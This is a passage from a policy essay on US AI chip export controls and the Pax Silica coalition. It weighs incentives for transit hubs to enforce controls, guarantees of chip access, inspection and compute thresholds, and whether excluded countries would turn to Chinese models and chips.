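The supplier also risks the hub adopting the controls on paper but not enforcing them on the transit trade. If nobody noticed, the hub would gain $700 million, twice as much as an honest hub. If honest hubs always keep their access, honesty is more profitable when cheats lose theirs more than half the time. But if honest hubs also lose access 20 percent of the time for unrelated political reasons, their expected gain falls to $210 million, and cheats would have to lose access more than 70 percent of the time for honesty to be more profitable. An unpredictable supplier therefore weakens the hub's reason to enforce the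 controls as well as its reason to adopt them.

A few American decisions are not enough to calculate the probability of withdrawal, but a cautious government would not assume that it is close to zero. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They recommend that states negotiate guarantees of access. Chips are a safer benefit than access to a model, which a developer can switch off at once, because installed chips keep running.

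### Would suppliers give up their discretion?

American officials have good reasons to avoid a fixed promise. A partner's government may change, a war may start, or a chip may prove more dangerous than expected. Officials also lose bargaining power once a country can claim chips as a right. Qualities such as courage would also be hard to write into an entry test. At the June summit, Helberg described relations with the UAE in terms of loyalty, praising "the courage that they've demonstrated", as The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports.

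A supplier could keep the right to withdraw in an emergency and still offer more certainty than it does now by promising to publish its reasons for withdrawing, give 180 days' notice except in an emergency, and complete existing orders. The American missile sanctions law is a partial precedent, because earlier partners kept their protection when Congress narrowed the exemption for adherents.

A statutory guarantee of chips would be harder to withdraw than a licence exception, because BIS can amend an exception at any time, while Congress would have to pass a new law to repeal the guarantee. The Atlantic Council argues that Pax Silica's members must see value in it beyond the next three years. A rule that the next administration can cancel would not offer that lasting value, but persuading Congress to guarantee chips to foreign countries would be difficult.

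### Can a fixed test work when governments cheat and technology changes?

A government that knows the test in advance can prepare for it, for example by passing a good law and enforcing it only when assessors visit. The best protection is to test what officials actually do. Scher and Thiergart say that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and have strong precedent. For example, a customs officer told to ignore certain shipments may be the only person who can reveal the order.

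Inspections could expose data centres' trade secrets. Belfield suggests inspecting only the largest sites and checking randomly chosen chips or racks. The hub would have to admit foreign inspectors or an independent agency, and the United States would have to accept that the hub might pass inspection.

Technical thresholds also go out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) notes that developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so any fixed limit on training operations gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover. The paper proposes an expert panel that revises the limits regularly. It cites the EU's AI Act as an example, since the European Commission can update the Act's thresholds without full parliamentary approval.

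The same procedure could keep a list of chips current, but updates would change the terms non-members had agreed to. A hub that accepts a TPP threshold of 4,800 in return for chips might have to turn away far more customers a year later if the threshold fell to 2,400. Non-members would therefore need seats on the panel, or at least the right to leave without penalty.

Non-members would also need time to change their laws. Given how slowly Singapore and Malaysia have copied Wassenaar revisions, a six-month deadline would put even governments acting in good faith in breach unless they first created a faster procedure. Suppliers could let a country keep its benefits during the transition if it controlled the most urgent items by emergency directive.

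### Would outsiders turn to China?

A club that withholds American technology may drive the countries it leaves out towards Chinese suppliers. For AI models, this is already realistic. The Chinese model Kimi K3 performs well enough for many uses, and a government that runs it on its own servers doesn't need anyone's continued permission. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend such open models as a hedge, but warn that they are more politically exposed than people commonly assume. Even the UAE and Singapore, which were admitted to Pax Silica, have built models on Alibaba's Qwen.

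Chips are harder to replace. Chinese companies still buy, rent and smuggle American chips in large numbers, which they would have less reason to do if Chinese factories made enough competitive ones. A hub that wanted Chinese chips would therefore compete with China's own AI companies for them.

This evidence is indirect, and the shortage may not last. China could also export some chips for political reasons even if its own companies didn't have enough. American sales to China make that easier, because each Nvidia chip that a Chinese company buys could free a Chinese-made one for export.

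Singapore and Kazakhstan have avoided choosing a side by joining both Pax Silica, the American coalition, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. But Chinese state media are hostile to Pax Silica. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain.

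China can put more pressure on these countries through minerals than through chips. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China makes 94 percent of permanent magnets, and reports that China has suspended its export controls on rare earths and some battery materials only until 10 January 2027. A small manufacturing country might fear losing those supplies more than it wants faster chip deliveries.

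A club is most likely to push countries towards China when it chooses members by alliance or investment, because outsiders then have no clear way to qualify. A published test would give Malaysia or Indonesia a reason to wait before filling a data centre with Chinese hardware, provided that countries that passed it actually received chips.
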